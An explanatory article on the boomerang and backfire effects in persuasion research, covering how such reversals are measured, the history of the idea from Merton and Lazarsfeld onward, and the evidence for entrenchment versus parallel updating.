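# The boomerang effect in science communication: when contrary evidence strengthens a belief

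## What a boomerang effect is

A boomerang effect occurs when a message moves people away from the view it supports. For example, an advertisement against smoking might leave teenagers keener to smoke, or a leaflet on vaccine safety might leave its readers more worried than people who never saw it. Researchers in psychology, communication and political science have studied such reversals since the 1940s. This research matters in practice because people often cite the risk of a reversal as a reason not to correct misinformation.

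The reversal can appear in a belief (what someone takes to be true), an attitude (what someone favours or opposes) or behaviour, and these do not always change together. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), reports that false information has large effects on beliefs but much smaller effects on attitudes and intentions. A message could therefore leave people better informed about climate change and still strengthen their opposition to a carbon tax.

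The backfire effect is a narrower kind of boomerang effect, in which correcting a false claim strengthens belief in it. The best-known case comes from the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, who reported in 2010 that American conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading that nobody had found any. Wood and Porter (2019) challenge that experiment in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. Psychologists have proposed two mechanisms. In worldview backfire, the correction threatens a person's politics or identity. In familiarity backfire, the correction has to repeat the false claim ("the vaccine will not alter your DNA"), which makes it feel familiar and therefore true.

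Published papers use these terms more loosely than the definitions above. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* notes that climate researchers apply both words to messages that increase political polarisation. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* uses "backfire" for several side effects of short videos about manipulation tactics, including a poorer ability to judge harmless content. A side effect is a boomerang only if it is the opposite of what the sender intended.

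### The comparison behind every claim

Detecting a boomerang effect requires an estimate of what people would have believed without the message. Suppose 60% of a town's residents oppose water fluoridation after a campaign in its favour. The campaign worked if 70% would have opposed fluoridation without it, but boomeranged if only 50% would have. In *The Boomerang Effect*, Byrne and Hart (2009) accept two ways of estimating this figure: using the same people's answers from before the message, or the answers of other people who saw a different message or none.

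Researchers have disagreed about which comparison a boomerang requires. Zhao (2017), in *Testing a Dual Path Framework of the Boomerang Effect*, traces the before-and-after method to the psychologists Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley, who subtracted a person's first position from the later one. In Zhao's example, a student who thinks tuition should rise by 10% reads an argument for a 30% rise and afterwards wants no rise, a boomerang of 10 percentage points.

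This method can mislead because answers change between the two occasions for reasons unrelated to the message. News breaks, people answer carelessly, and extreme answers tend to be milder the second time (regression to the mean). Asking for an opinion beforehand may also alert people to the researcher's aim, so Zhao preferred a control group, which does not get the message. If chance alone decides who gets it, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, and a later difference between them is due to the message. But with one answer per person, the researcher can compare averages and cannot tell which individuals changed their opinion. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* used both comparisons, asking the same questions before the correction, straight after it and a week later, and giving some participants no correction.

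The control group also has to be comparable to the group that received the message. Byrne and Hart cite a 1998 evaluation of D.A.R.E., an American programme that sends police officers into schools to warn pupils about drugs. Suburban children who took part used more drugs through high school than urban participants did, and more than suburban children in the control group. Only the comparison with the suburban control group can show a boomerang effect, because urban and suburban pupils differ in many ways besides their response to the programme.

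### A worked example

In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022), American adults rated their belief in 21 false claims on a scale from 0 to 10. One claim was that the gender pay gap exists because employers pay women less than men for the same job. The correction cited data from 25 countries in which women earned 98% of men's wages for the same job with the same employer, and attributed the gap mainly to the small share of women in senior posts. The figures that follow are invented to show how to read the result of such a test.

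Suppose the control group, which saw no correction, gives the claim an average rating of 5.0. If the group that read the correction averages 4.2, the correction has persuaded people. If it averages 5.6, the correction has boomeranged, and a boomerang caused by a correction is also a backfire effect. The treatment effect is the correction group's average minus the control group's, which is −0.8 in the first case and +0.6 in the second.

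Whether a drop of 0.8 points is large depends on how much people's answers vary. The standard deviation measures that variation. When answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average. With a standard deviation of 2.0, a drop of 0.8 points is 0.4 standard deviations. Expressing effects this way lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. One climate experiment, described below, measured support for policy on a scale from 3 to 21 with a standard deviation of 4.3, so an effect of 0.4 standard deviations would be about 1.7 points.

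An experiment tests only a sample of people, and another sample would have given a slightly different result. Researchers usually express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, which they calculate by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 2.0, the standard error of the difference is √(2²/200 + 2²/200) = 0.2, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.4 points, to either side of the estimate. The boomerang of +0.6 then has an interval from +0.2 to +1.0, all of it above zero. With only 50 people in each group, the same +0.6 has an interval from −0.2 to +1.4. This interval includes zero and a small persuasive effect, so the smaller study has not established a boomerang.

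An average over everybody can also conceal camps. Suppose that, without a correction, people who tend to accept the claim rate it at 8 and people who tend to doubt it rate it at 3. Three patterns are easy to confuse:

| What happens | Believers, without → with correction | Doubters, without → with correction | Gap between camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel updating | 8.0 → 7.2 | 3.0 → 2.2 | stays at 5.0 |
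| Only the doubters move | 8.0 → 8.0 | 3.0 → 2.2 | grows from 5.0 to 5.8 |
| Boomerang among believers | 8.0 → 8.6 | 3.0 → 2.2 | grows from 5.0 to 6.4 |

In parallel updating, both groups' belief ratings drop by 0.8. The believers are still at 7.2, and an observer who saw only that figure might call them immune to evidence, though they moved as far as the doubters did. A scale can also make a boomerang among the most convinced look like no change because, as Zhao points out, someone who starts at the top has no room to move up.

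### Results that look like a boomerang

A widening gap between two groups is probably the result most easily mistaken for a boomerang effect, in which a message moves people away from the position it supports. *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication* (Hart and Nisbet, 2012) reports an experiment that found both. Hart and Nisbet recruited 240 adults at shopping malls in rural New York State. A third read an invented news story about nearby farmers whom climate change might expose to diseases such as West Nile virus, a third read the same story about farmers in Georgia or France, and the rest read nothing. Everyone then rated their support for government action on climate change. When the farmers were local, Democrats' support rose and Republicans' support did not differ from the control group's, so the parties moved apart without a boomerang effect. When the farmers were distant, Republicans'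 support fell below that of Republicans who had read nothing, which is a boomerang effect. The evidence is modest, because neither story changed average support across the whole sample and the reversal comes from splitting groups of about 80 people by party.

Byrne and Hart distinguish boomerangs from null effects, in which a message changes nothing. But an average of no change can hide two opposite reactions. In the 1940s, the sociologists Robert Merton and Paul Lazarsfeld studied an American propaganda film that, on balance, made viewers no more willing to support going to war. Jeřábek (2011), in *Merton and Lazarsfeld*, recounts what the researchers learned from interviews. Scenes of Nazi cruelty made viewers want to fight, but shots of Nazi soldiers in action made them afraid to, and the two reactions cancelled out.

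Corrections also tend to work only partly, and psychologists call what remains of the false claim's effect the continued influence effect. Suppose people who never met a false claim rate it at 3.0, people who read it rate it at 5.0, and people who read it and then a correction rate it at 3.8. The correction has removed 1.2 of the 2.0 points that the claim added, and the remaining 0.8 is continued influence. The correction should be judged against the 5.0, so it is a mistake to treat the 0.8 as backfire. The 3.0 is the right baseline when people first meet the claim in a fact-check. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences* therefore includes a group that saw only the fact-check and a group that saw neither the claim nor the fact-check.

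The gains from a correction also fade. If belief falls from 5.0 to 4.2 on the day of a correction and stands at 4.9 three weeks later, it has risen since the correction but is still below its starting point. *Processing political misinformation* reports no worldview backfire because, in both of its experiments, belief in the false statements stayed below where it had been before the explanations.

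### How the idea developed

Jeřábek shows that Merton and Lazarsfeld were already using the name "boomerang effect" in 1943, although textbooks often date the effect to 1953. Their 1943 paper describes four cases in which wartime propaganda had the opposite effect on audiences from the one its makers intended. *Don't Be a Sucker* (Cooper and Schneider, 1948), a study for the American Jewish Committee of an anti-discrimination film, has a chapter titled "Boomerang".

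What Hovland, Janis and Kelley added in *Communication and Persuasion* (1953) was a set of conditions that make a boomerang more likely:

- Weak arguments come from a source the audience already regards badly.
- The message is so unclear that people mistake which position it supports.
- It stirs up aggression or strong emotion and does nothing to relieve it.
- It teaches people what their own group's norms are, and they conform to them more closely.
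- Agreeing with it would mean departing from the group, at the price of guilt or punishment.
- Its position lies so far from the audience's own that the contrast strengthens the original view.

A good deal of later work develops one of these conditions. For example, the condition about aggression anticipates reactance theory, which explains how people resist threats to their freedom to decide.

In a 2009 synthesis, Byrne and Hart collected reversals from campaigns on smoking, alcohol, drugs and nutrition and from commercial and political advertising, and sorted them into two types. In the first, people take in a harmful element of the message at the expense of the intended one, as could happen if a suicide-prevention campaign made suicide look common. In the second, people understand the message as intended but resist complying. In one study, tenth-graders were more likely to say they would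 soon try a cigarette if an anti-smoking message explicitly told them not to smoke. The synthesis is good evidence that reversals happen in many settings, but it cannot show how often they happen, because Byrne and Hart searched specifically for them.

Science communicators took an interest in the boomerang effect because it seemed to refute the deficit model, their field's working assumption. The model holds that people disagree with scientists because they lack information, so more facts will bring the public closer to the scientific consensus. Hart and Nisbet presented their result as a challenge to the model and pointed to American opinion on climate change, where the gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether humans are the main cause of warming grew from 16 percentage points in 2003 to 29 in 2008. A gap in polls can widen for many reasons, even if exposure to the evidence didn't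 move either party away from it. Refuting the deficit model also doesn't require a boomerang effect, since the model would be wrong if facts changed nobody's mind. Parallel updating would refute only part of the model, because information would move everyone toward the scientists' view without producing agreement.

Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) reviewed the studies in *Searching for the backfire effect* and concluded that the effect is not robust, and van der Linden and colleagues call it fairly rare. Researchers still disagree about when and why reversals happen, if they do.

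Researchers who expect entrenchment argue that people with a strong commitment to a view, especially a political one, resist contrary evidence and become more convinced. Those who expect parallel updating argue that people in every camp move toward the evidence by similar amounts, so disagreement persists even though no one moves away from the evidence. Reactance theorists argue that people who feel pressured become angry enough to reject a message they might otherwise have accepted. Some philosophers and modellers of reasoning argue that moving away from the evidence can be rational, because a person who distrusts a source has reason to treat its evidence for a claim as evidence against that claim.

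## The case that contrary evidence entrenches committed people

Researchers who expect entrenchment accept that evidence often persuades people. But they argue that when evidence contradicts a belief that is part of someone's identity, as it may for a party loyalist or a devout church member, the effort of resisting it can leave that person more certain than before. They see this as a form of motivated reasoning, in which people treat evidence in ways that lead to the conclusion they want.

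### How resistance could strengthen a belief

The process begins with a threat to identity. *When Beliefs Yield* (Cohen et al.) gives the example of someone who believes that executions deter murder. This is a factual judgement, but it may also support the person's sense of being a conservative. If so, evidence that executions do not deter murder threatens a source of self-esteem, and people tend to respond to such threats by judging the evidence defensively.

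The threatened person then examines the evidence more closely than they would good news. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found in two experiments that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, worked harder to refute them and judged them weaker. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found in 2006 that people also took longer to read unwelcome evidence about gun control and affirmative action. *Belief-Contradicting Evidence and the Afterlife* (2018) mentions this as a possible sign that readers were discounting the evidence. But people could equally read slowly because they take an uncomfortable argument seriously, so the refutations that Edwards and Smith recorded are better evidence of resistance.

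A belief could gain strength at this third step, because refuting an argument means searching memory for objections. *When Corrections Fail* (2010), which reports Nyhan and Reifler's Iraq experiment, takes this explanation from Lodge and Taber. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty usually has in mind two reasons for it and one against, and an article adds a second reason against. If the supporter recalls four more reasons in favour while arguing with the article, the ratio goes from two to one to six to two, and the supporter ends up more certain. A supporter who recalls only one more reason ends at three to two and is less certain than before, despite having argued back.

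Counterarguing produces a boomerang only when it outweighs the new evidence, and most resistance should be too weak to do that. Nyhan and Reifler cite one experiment in which resistance apparently was strong enough. In a mock election run by the political scientist David Redlawsk in 2002, some participants liked their preferred candidate more after learning something bad about the candidate. Hart and Nisbet add that these participants spent more time on the unwelcome information, as the theory predicts.

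Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale who studied public disputes over science, explained why even people who are good at reasoning might reason this way. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate. But in a community where that opinion signals loyalty, a person who holds the wrong one can lose friends, customers and standing. Kahan therefore argued that protecting the group's belief serves the individual, although a society in which everybody does so may fail to act on what scientists know. He called this habit identity-protective cognition.

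This account predicts that skilled reasoners will disagree more, since they are better at defending their side. In a 2012 survey of about 1,500 American adults, Kahan and colleagues found the widest gap over climate risk among people who scored highest on scientific literacy and numeracy. Hart and Nisbet cite similar surveys by the sociologist Lawrence Hamilton, in which Democrats with more education saw a greater threat from climate change and Republicans with more education saw a smaller one. Such surveys cannot show that skill causes the gap, because educated people also follow politics more closely and know better what their party thinks.

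Kahan's argument also better explains why people keep a belief than why they come to hold it more strongly. A Republican who dismisses a climate report keeps her friends just as surely as one who becomes more sceptical after reading it. Explaining the increase in scepticism still requires Lodge and Taber's step, in which arguing back leaves people with more supporting reasons in mind than before.

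Nyhan and Reifler also accept a limit on the theory. They cite the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez, who argued that people judge unwelcome information by a higher standard but give in when it is plentiful or clear enough. Redlawsk and colleagues later suggested that people who meet enough contrary information become anxious and start to weigh it more fairly. The theory therefore predicts that contrary evidence will strengthen a belief when commitment is strong and the evidence leaves some room for argument.

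### The failed prophecy

The most famous case of entrenchment is a group that expected the end of the world. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who said extraterrestrials had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. The group expected flying saucers to rescue them beforehand. The psychologists and several paid observers joined, posing as believers, and were present when no saucer came. According to the book, Martin then said she had received a message that the group's goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood, and members who had avoided reporters began to seek them out and spread the news.

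Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. *Belief in the Face of Contrary Evidence* (Alcock, 2018) recounts that members had given up jobs and possessions and had to choose between admitting foolishness and believing that their faith had saved the world. *When Prophecy Fails* set out five conditions for such a reaction. The belief must have affected the believer's conduct, the believer must have taken a step that is hard to undo, events must be able to refute the belief, the believer must recognise the refutation, and other believers must offer support afterwards.

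The independent scholar Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, checked this account against Festinger's newly unsealed papers at the University of Michigan. The account depends on the group having made little effort to recruit before the prophecy failed and a great deal afterwards, but Kelly found extensive recruiting beforehand. *When Prophecy Fails* reports that apparently none of the more than fifty editors and publishers who received a letter about the prophecy in August 1954 printed it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*. Riecken's own notes from 18 December, three days before the expected flood, describe "a great deal of proselytizing".

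Belief also faded afterwards. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a physical rescue. She taught for decades under another name, but Kelly found no mention of the failed prophecy or the message about the cancelled flood in the 24 volumes of teachings her later followers compiled.

The researchers had also influenced the group they were observing. Members treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out of the house, and Martin fell into despair. Her chief follower, the physician Charles Laughead, went after him. Riecken pretended to be losing his faith and asked for help, and Laughead answered that he had given up nearly everything and "can't afford to doubt". Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message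 about the cancelled flood only after that. Laughead's reply sounds like a textbook case of someone holding on to a belief because of what he had given up for it, but he was responding to a researcher's pretended doubts.

In *Alarm Bells Went Off*, The Debrief's news report on Kelly's findings, the historian Aaron Gulyas replies that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting, since Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO belief after the prophecy failed. He also thinks that flaws in the original study do little damage to the theory of cognitive dissonance. He is probably right about the theory, which other kinds of evidence support, but Kelly has the better argument about the case itself. Martin and the Laugheads already believed in extraterrestrial contact before they met, and events refuted only one prediction, tied to a specific date, which they stopped defending.

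Other failed prophecies don't support the case either. Kelly lists an apocalyptic Pentecostal group whose members did not start recruiting when their prophecy failed in the early 1960s, a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm, and two studies in which Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after a predicted date proved wrong.

The psychologist Daniel Batson looked for the same reaction under more controlled conditions in 1975. He asked 50 high-school girls to declare publicly whether they believed in the divinity of Jesus, then gave them an invented news report that scholars had proved the main writings of the New Testament fraudulent. Believers who accepted the report as true then expressed a stronger belief than before. Believers who dismissed it did not, and neither did the girls who had not believed. The result fits dissonance theory closely, since only someone who accepts the evidence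 has a contradiction to resolve. But Batson did not assign the girls to accept or reject the report, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that affected their later answers.

### Two studies of the death penalty

The best-known laboratory evidence comes from *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The psychologists surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates, picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of capital punishment, and gave both groups the same mixed evidence. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they do not. For each study, students saw first the result alone and then a description of the method with criticisms, and each time they rated how much their views had changed on a scale from −8 to +8. This account of the procedure comes from Guess and Coppock (2020),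 who later repeated the experiment.

Both camps judged the studies by their conclusions. On average, supporters of capital punishment rated the study that found deterrence 1.4 for how convincing it was, and the other study −1.8. Opponents rated them −2.1 and 0.1. Supporters said the two studies together had moved them 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

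The separate figures for each study make a stronger case for entrenchment than these totals. They show the average change in attitude that students reported, with positive numbers meaning more support for capital punishment:

| Study the students read | Supporters, result only | Supporters, after details and criticism | Opponents, result only | Opponents, after details and criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
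| Executions deter murder | +1.3 | +0.8 | +0.4 | −0.9 |
| Executions do not deter murder | −0.7 | +0.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

When students saw only a result, both camps said they had moved in the direction of the evidence. After they had read the method and the criticisms, supporters said that the study against deterrence had made them more favourable to capital punishment, and opponents said that the study for deterrence had made them less favourable. The theory predicts this order, with the reversal coming once people have material to argue with. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy (2017) attributes the reversal to uneven scrutiny, in which each side finds the flaws in the unwelcome study, misses those in the welcome one, and believes it has gained one good piece of evidence and lost nothing.

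The problem with these numbers is that the students themselves reported how far their views had moved. Someone who strongly favours capital punishment may report becoming more in favour just to show which side they are on. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and found polarisation on capital punishment in reported change, generally stronger among people with extreme attitudes. According to Guess and Coppock, however, no replication that measured the difference between people's opinions before and after the evidence has found polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, reached a less sweeping conclusion. They separated people who moved from a moderate view to an extreme one from people who had no view and formed one, and found that the first kind of change happened, but infrequently.

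Subtracting the earlier opinion from the later one can also be misleading here. The psychologists chose students for their firm views, so the students' scores were likely to regress toward the mean, which could cancel out a real half-point shift toward the extreme.

Only a control group can separate the two, and the 1979 experiment had none, since every student read both studies. In their replication, Guess and Coppock gave 118 people the same mixture of evidence in 2014. Supporters said they had moved 2.6 points in favour and opponents 3.1 points against, larger shifts than in 1979. These 118 were part of a larger experiment that randomly assigned people to receive evidence for, against or both. When the groups were compared, people on both sides had moved in the direction of the evidence.

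Biased judgement of the studies appeared in both 1979 and 2014, so that finding looks solid. It does not establish a boomerang effect, because a person can call a study poor and still become slightly less sure of the view it contradicts.

### Corrections in news stories

Nyhan and Reifler tested corrections of false claims instead of mixed evidence, which is a much more direct test of worldview backfire. In autumn 2005, they asked 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest to read a news story about a campaign speech in which President George W. Bush warned that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. For a randomly chosen group, the story also described the Duelfer Report, in which American investigators found that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and no active programme to make them before the invasion. The students then rated their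 agreement, from 1 to 5, with a statement that Iraq had had such weapons.

The correction changed nothing on average but affected liberals and conservatives differently. Among the 33 students to the right of centre, the share who agreed rose from 32% without the correction to 64% with it. Among everyone else it fell from 22% to 13%. Nyhan and Reifler considered whether conservatives had simply distrusted the news media. They answered that distrust should lead people to ignore a correction, whereas these students had moved away from it. (Whether a distrusted source can give someone a good reason to move away is a separate dispute, and this experiment did not measure trust.)

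The doubling comes from only 33 conservatives. If they divided about evenly between the two versions, a 95% confidence interval for the 32-point rise runs from roughly zero to 64 points. Nyhan and Reifler's regression, which uses the whole scale and all 130 students, did find a statistically significant rise among conservatives. The wording of the statement also raises doubt, because it asserted both that Iraq had weapons and that Saddam had managed to hide or destroy them just before American troops arrived. A conservative who accepted the report could find the statement more plausible afterwards, because hidden weapons would explain why investigators found none.

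The researchers repeated the experiment in spring 2006, in a set of tests with 197 students, using a shorter story and a simpler statement. This time the correction made conservatives more likely to accept that Iraq had no such weapons. Nyhan and Reifler suggest several explanations, including that the Bush administration had stopped using the weapons to justify the war, that conservatives now cared less about Iraq, and that the clearer wording left less room for argument.

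They then looked at the 34 students who called Iraq the country's most important problem. Among the eight conservatives in this group, the estimated effect of the correction leaned toward backfire but missed even a lenient threshold for significance. The researchers thought of this analysis after seeing the main result and said it "pushes the data to the limit". Some later accounts overstate the finding by presenting it as backfire surviving among the most committed.

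The tax-cut test from the same spring provides better evidence. Students read a statement by Bush that tax cuts had helped to increase government revenue, and for some of them the story added that revenue had fallen sharply after the first cuts in 2001 and had not recovered by 2004. Among 60 conservatives, 36% of those who read the story without the correction agreed that the cuts had raised revenue, compared with 67% of those who read it with the correction. If the two groups were of similar size, the confidence interval for that difference runs from about 7 to 55 points. Agreement among the other students hardly differed between the two versions.

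Two further tests corrected claims that the researchers expected to appeal to liberals. One corrected the belief that Bush had banned stem cell research, when he had only limited federal funding for it. The correction reduced the belief among centrists and conservatives but did not change it among liberals. The other corrected a claim in Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11* about the motives for the war in Afghanistan and produced no significant result of importance to the paper. Two of the five tests produced a significant backfire among the group that the researchers expected to resist, and both concerned statements by a sitting Republican president. Nyhan and Reifler suggest this may be because liberals in 2006 had less reason to defend the Democrats' defeated candidates than conservatives had to defend Bush.

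In 2013 Nyhan and Reifler, with the physician Peter Ubel, reported another backfire in *The Hazards of Correcting Myths About Health Care Reform*. The study concerned Sarah Palin's claim that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels" to decide whether sick and elderly people deserved care. Members of an online panel read an article about the claim, with or without a passage in which experts refuted it. The refutation reduced belief in death panels among people who disliked Palin, and among Palin's admirers who knew little about politics. Among admirers who knew a lot about politics, it strengthened both belief in death panels and opposition to the reform.

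This pattern fits the theory, since people who know more can recall more counterarguments. But Nyhan and Reifler had checked for the same pattern in their earlier experiments and found that political knowledge did not significantly change how ideology shaped the effect of a correction. The Palin finding also comes from a small part of the sample, people who both liked Palin and knew a lot about politics, and the more ways a researcher can divide a sample, the more likely it is that one part will show a reversal by chance.

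### Climate messages and party loyalty

Hart and Nisbet extended the theory from false claims to science news, and science communicators often have their paper in mind when they warn of boomerangs. They thought that climate change had become a marker of party membership, so Republicans would look for reasons to distance themselves from a climate story. Readers might feel little connection with victims such as farmers far away, and Hart and Nisbet expected Republicans to use that distance as a reason.

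Both versions of the invented news story used the same photographs of eight farmers, and only the headline, names and text placed the farmers nearby or far away. Participants rated their party affiliation from 0 (strong Democrat) to 6 (strong Republican). They also rated three statements about taxing and regulating polluting industries and whether any action was needed, and these ratings made up a policy support score from 3 to 21.

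Averaged over everybody, neither story changed support. The result that made the paper famous is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the distant story depended on party. Its standardised coefficient was −0.34, and in points on the 21-point scale the regression implies roughly:

change in support ≈ 2.3 − 0.9 × party score

A strong Democrat (score 0) who read about distant farmers would be about 2.3 points more supportive than one who read nothing. The effect is zero near a score of 2.6, the sample's average. At 4.5, the score Hart and Nisbet used to represent strong Republicans, support is about 1.75 points lower, or 0.4 standard deviations. For the nearby farmers, the interaction coefficient was −0.19, and the implied change at 4.5 is a small drop that Hart and Nisbet treat as no change. The paper reports this weaker interaction as significant at p < 0.05 in one place and only at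 p < 0.10 in another.

A score of 4.5 lies halfway between "lean Republican" and "Republican", so the label "strong" overstates how partisan these people were. The sample leaned Democratic and already favoured action, with an average support score of 16.4. If a third of the participants leaned Republican, each condition of about 80 people had roughly 27 Republicans. The regression fits a straight line through everyone, so the Democrats' answers influence the estimate for Republicans. If the story greatly increased support among strong Democrats and had no effect on anyone from the middle of the scale rightward, the line could still show a negative effect at the Republican end.

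The averages partly address this worry. If Democrats' support rose and the overall average stayed the same, other participants' support must have fallen. But with groups of 80, the average is uncertain by about a point in either direction, so support may have risen modestly overall while Republicans' support stayed the same. The regression explained 29.0% of the differences in support without the two interactions and 31.2% with them.

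Hart and Nisbet also tested the proposed mechanism by asking readers how much they identified with the farmers. Democrats identified equally with near and distant farmers, while independents and Republicans identified less with distant ones. People who identified more with the farmers supported climate policy more. This helps to explain why the distant story produced less support than the nearby one among Republicans. It cannot explain the boomerang, in which the distant story produced less support than no story at all, because the control group had no farmers to identify with.

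Hart and Nisbet's outcome was support for taxes and regulation, and their regression treated belief in human-caused climate change as a background variable. A Republican could accept everything in the story and still decide, on learning that the victims were French, that American industry should not pay to protect them. That would be a boomerang in attitude, but not evidence that people reject facts to defend an identity. Hart and Nisbet advise caution in generalising from one study.

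In a 2014 experiment, Jack Zhou, then finishing a doctorate at Duke University, gave more than 470 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents a message that called climate change an issue worth caring about. *Polarization may cause climate communication to backfire* (2016), the university's announcement of the study, describes four versions of the message. Those about the economy and national security appealed to Republican concerns, and those about moral justice and natural disasters appealed to Democratic ones. Zhou attributed each version to either a fictional Republican congressman or a fictional Democratic one. All eight combinations left readers more opposed to government action than a control group that had only thought about climate change as a political issue. Readers also became less willing to act personally and less ambivalent in their opposition. The effects were two to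 three times as large among the roughly one-third of participants with a strong interest in politics.

Zhou's result is the strongest of the climate findings because the sample consisted of the people the theory is about and the effect was larger among the more committed. The agreement between the eight messages is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhou compared them all with the same control group. If that group happened to contain Republicans who were unusually supportive of climate action, every message would have seemed to backfire. With about 50 people in each group, such a chance difference is plausible. Like Hart and Nisbet, Zhou also measured opposition to action, which can increase without any change in factual beliefs.

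The experiments also disagree about who should deliver unwelcome evidence. If people resist a message because it seems to come from the other side, as the identity theory holds, they should resist it less when it comes from their own. Levy describes a later experiment by Nyhan and Reifler, on myths about Obama's policies, that fits this prediction. Conservatives' attitudes to Obama worsened when a liberal channel reported a correction from a liberal think tank, but the correction succeeded when a conservative channel reported it from a conservative source. Yet Republicans in Zhou's study moved away from the message's position even when a Republican congressman delivered it. Attributing a story to Fox News or the *New York Times* also made no difference in Nyhan and Reifler's 2006 experiments, though they suspected that changing the name at the top of the page was too subtle. *Misinformation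 and Fact checking*, their advice to journalists, recommends sources from the audience's own party and warns against drawing attention to partisanship.

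## The case that people move toward the evidence in parallel

The fullest case for parallel updating is Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022). Coppock claims that information moves everyone in the same direction and by about the same amount, whatever their starting view. The book draws on 23 randomised experiments, according to a profile of Coppock by EGAP, a network of researchers who study politics.

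Coppock introduces the idea with an experiment on tax. Some participants read a newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul argued for a single 14.5% rate of income tax, and others read nothing. All then rated a flat tax from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favour). About 1,000 participants came from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. A separate group was made up of policy professionals, such as political staffers and journalists in Washington. Among people who had read nothing, Democrats and Republicans were just over one point apart on Mechanical Turk and about 2.5 points apart among the professionals. In both samples, the article moved both parties between half a point and a full point toward the flat tax.

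Coppock thinks people often mistake anger at a messenger for a failure to persuade. He imagines a progressive whose uncle argues for a border wall with Mexico over Thanksgiving dinner. Afterward, the listener likes the uncle much less, and the wall slightly less because of the sort of people who seem to support it. But the uncle's talk of security threats makes the listener a little more willing to spend on other border measures. Coppock attributes the fall in support for the wall to a group cue, a signal about who holds a view, and his claim does not cover such cues.

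This distinction partly answers Zhou's climate experiment, in which every message combined an argument with a party cue. But a cue cannot easily explain why Republicans moved away even from a Republican congressman. In *Endorsements vs. Information* (2025), Coppock and three colleagues studied the two influences side by side in an experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic and reported both backlash and parallel persuasion.

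Coppock also separates a strong version of his thesis from a weak one. The strong version is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone. He concedes that this is false, because any large enough experiment will find some difference between groups. The weak version is that no group moves away from the evidence on average, and this is the version that conflicts with the theory of entrenchment.

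### Random assignment to evidence on either side

The 1979 death penalty study had no comparison group. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock recorded people's opinions in a first survey, invited them back for a second, and randomly assigned the evidence each person saw. They could therefore compare supporters of a policy who saw evidence against it with similar supporters who did not.

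The gun control experiment took place in June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. A nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans saw invented research showing that gun laws reduce deaths and assaults, invented research showing the opposite, or no research. On a scale combining four questions about specific policies, neither kind of evidence had a clear effect on supporters or opponents of gun control. On a simpler question about stricter gun laws in general, the evidence against gun control lowered support by about 7 percentage points among people who had favoured it. The evidence for gun control raised support among opponents by about 2 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from roughly −6 to +10, so a modest boomerang effect in that group is still possible.

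The minimum wage experiment produced much larger movements. Each of 1,170 people from Mechanical Turk watched two videos. Most saw arguments for or against a higher minimum wage, and 93 people saw neutral videos about state wage laws as a control. Guess and Coppock then asked what the federal minimum wage, then $7.25 an hour, should be. The table shows how much higher or lower the answers were than those of people who had watched one video from each side:

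| Opinion in the first survey | After two videos in favour | After two videos against |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed to a higher minimum wage | +$0.60 | −$0.70 |
| Moderate | +$1.51 | −$0.93 |
| In favour of a higher minimum wage | +$1.40 | −$1.70 |

All three groups moved toward the position in the videos, but supporters moved more than twice as far as opponents. Comparing the groups with people who saw neutral videos, a stricter test, changes the sizes of these shifts but not their directions. Opponents who watched two videos against a higher wage wanted a wage about 10 cents lower than opponents in the control group did, and opponents who watched two in favour wanted one about $1.20 higher. Some of this movement may be anchoring, since some of the videos mentioned particular wages and viewers may have repeated a figure. But people also moved toward the videos when Guess and Coppock asked only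 whether they favoured an increase.

In their death penalty experiment, Guess and Coppock invited back only people with clear and consistent views, and 683 took part. Each participant read two research reports, which could find that executions reduce crime, that they increase it, or neither. Reading two reports that executions reduce crime, rather than two that they increase it, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a 7-point scale among both supporters and opponents. Support for the death penalty rose by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.22 among opponents, so the two groups moved in parallel on the factual question but less evenly on the policy. Because every participant read reports, the experiment cannot show whether simply reading about the death penalty hardened both sides.

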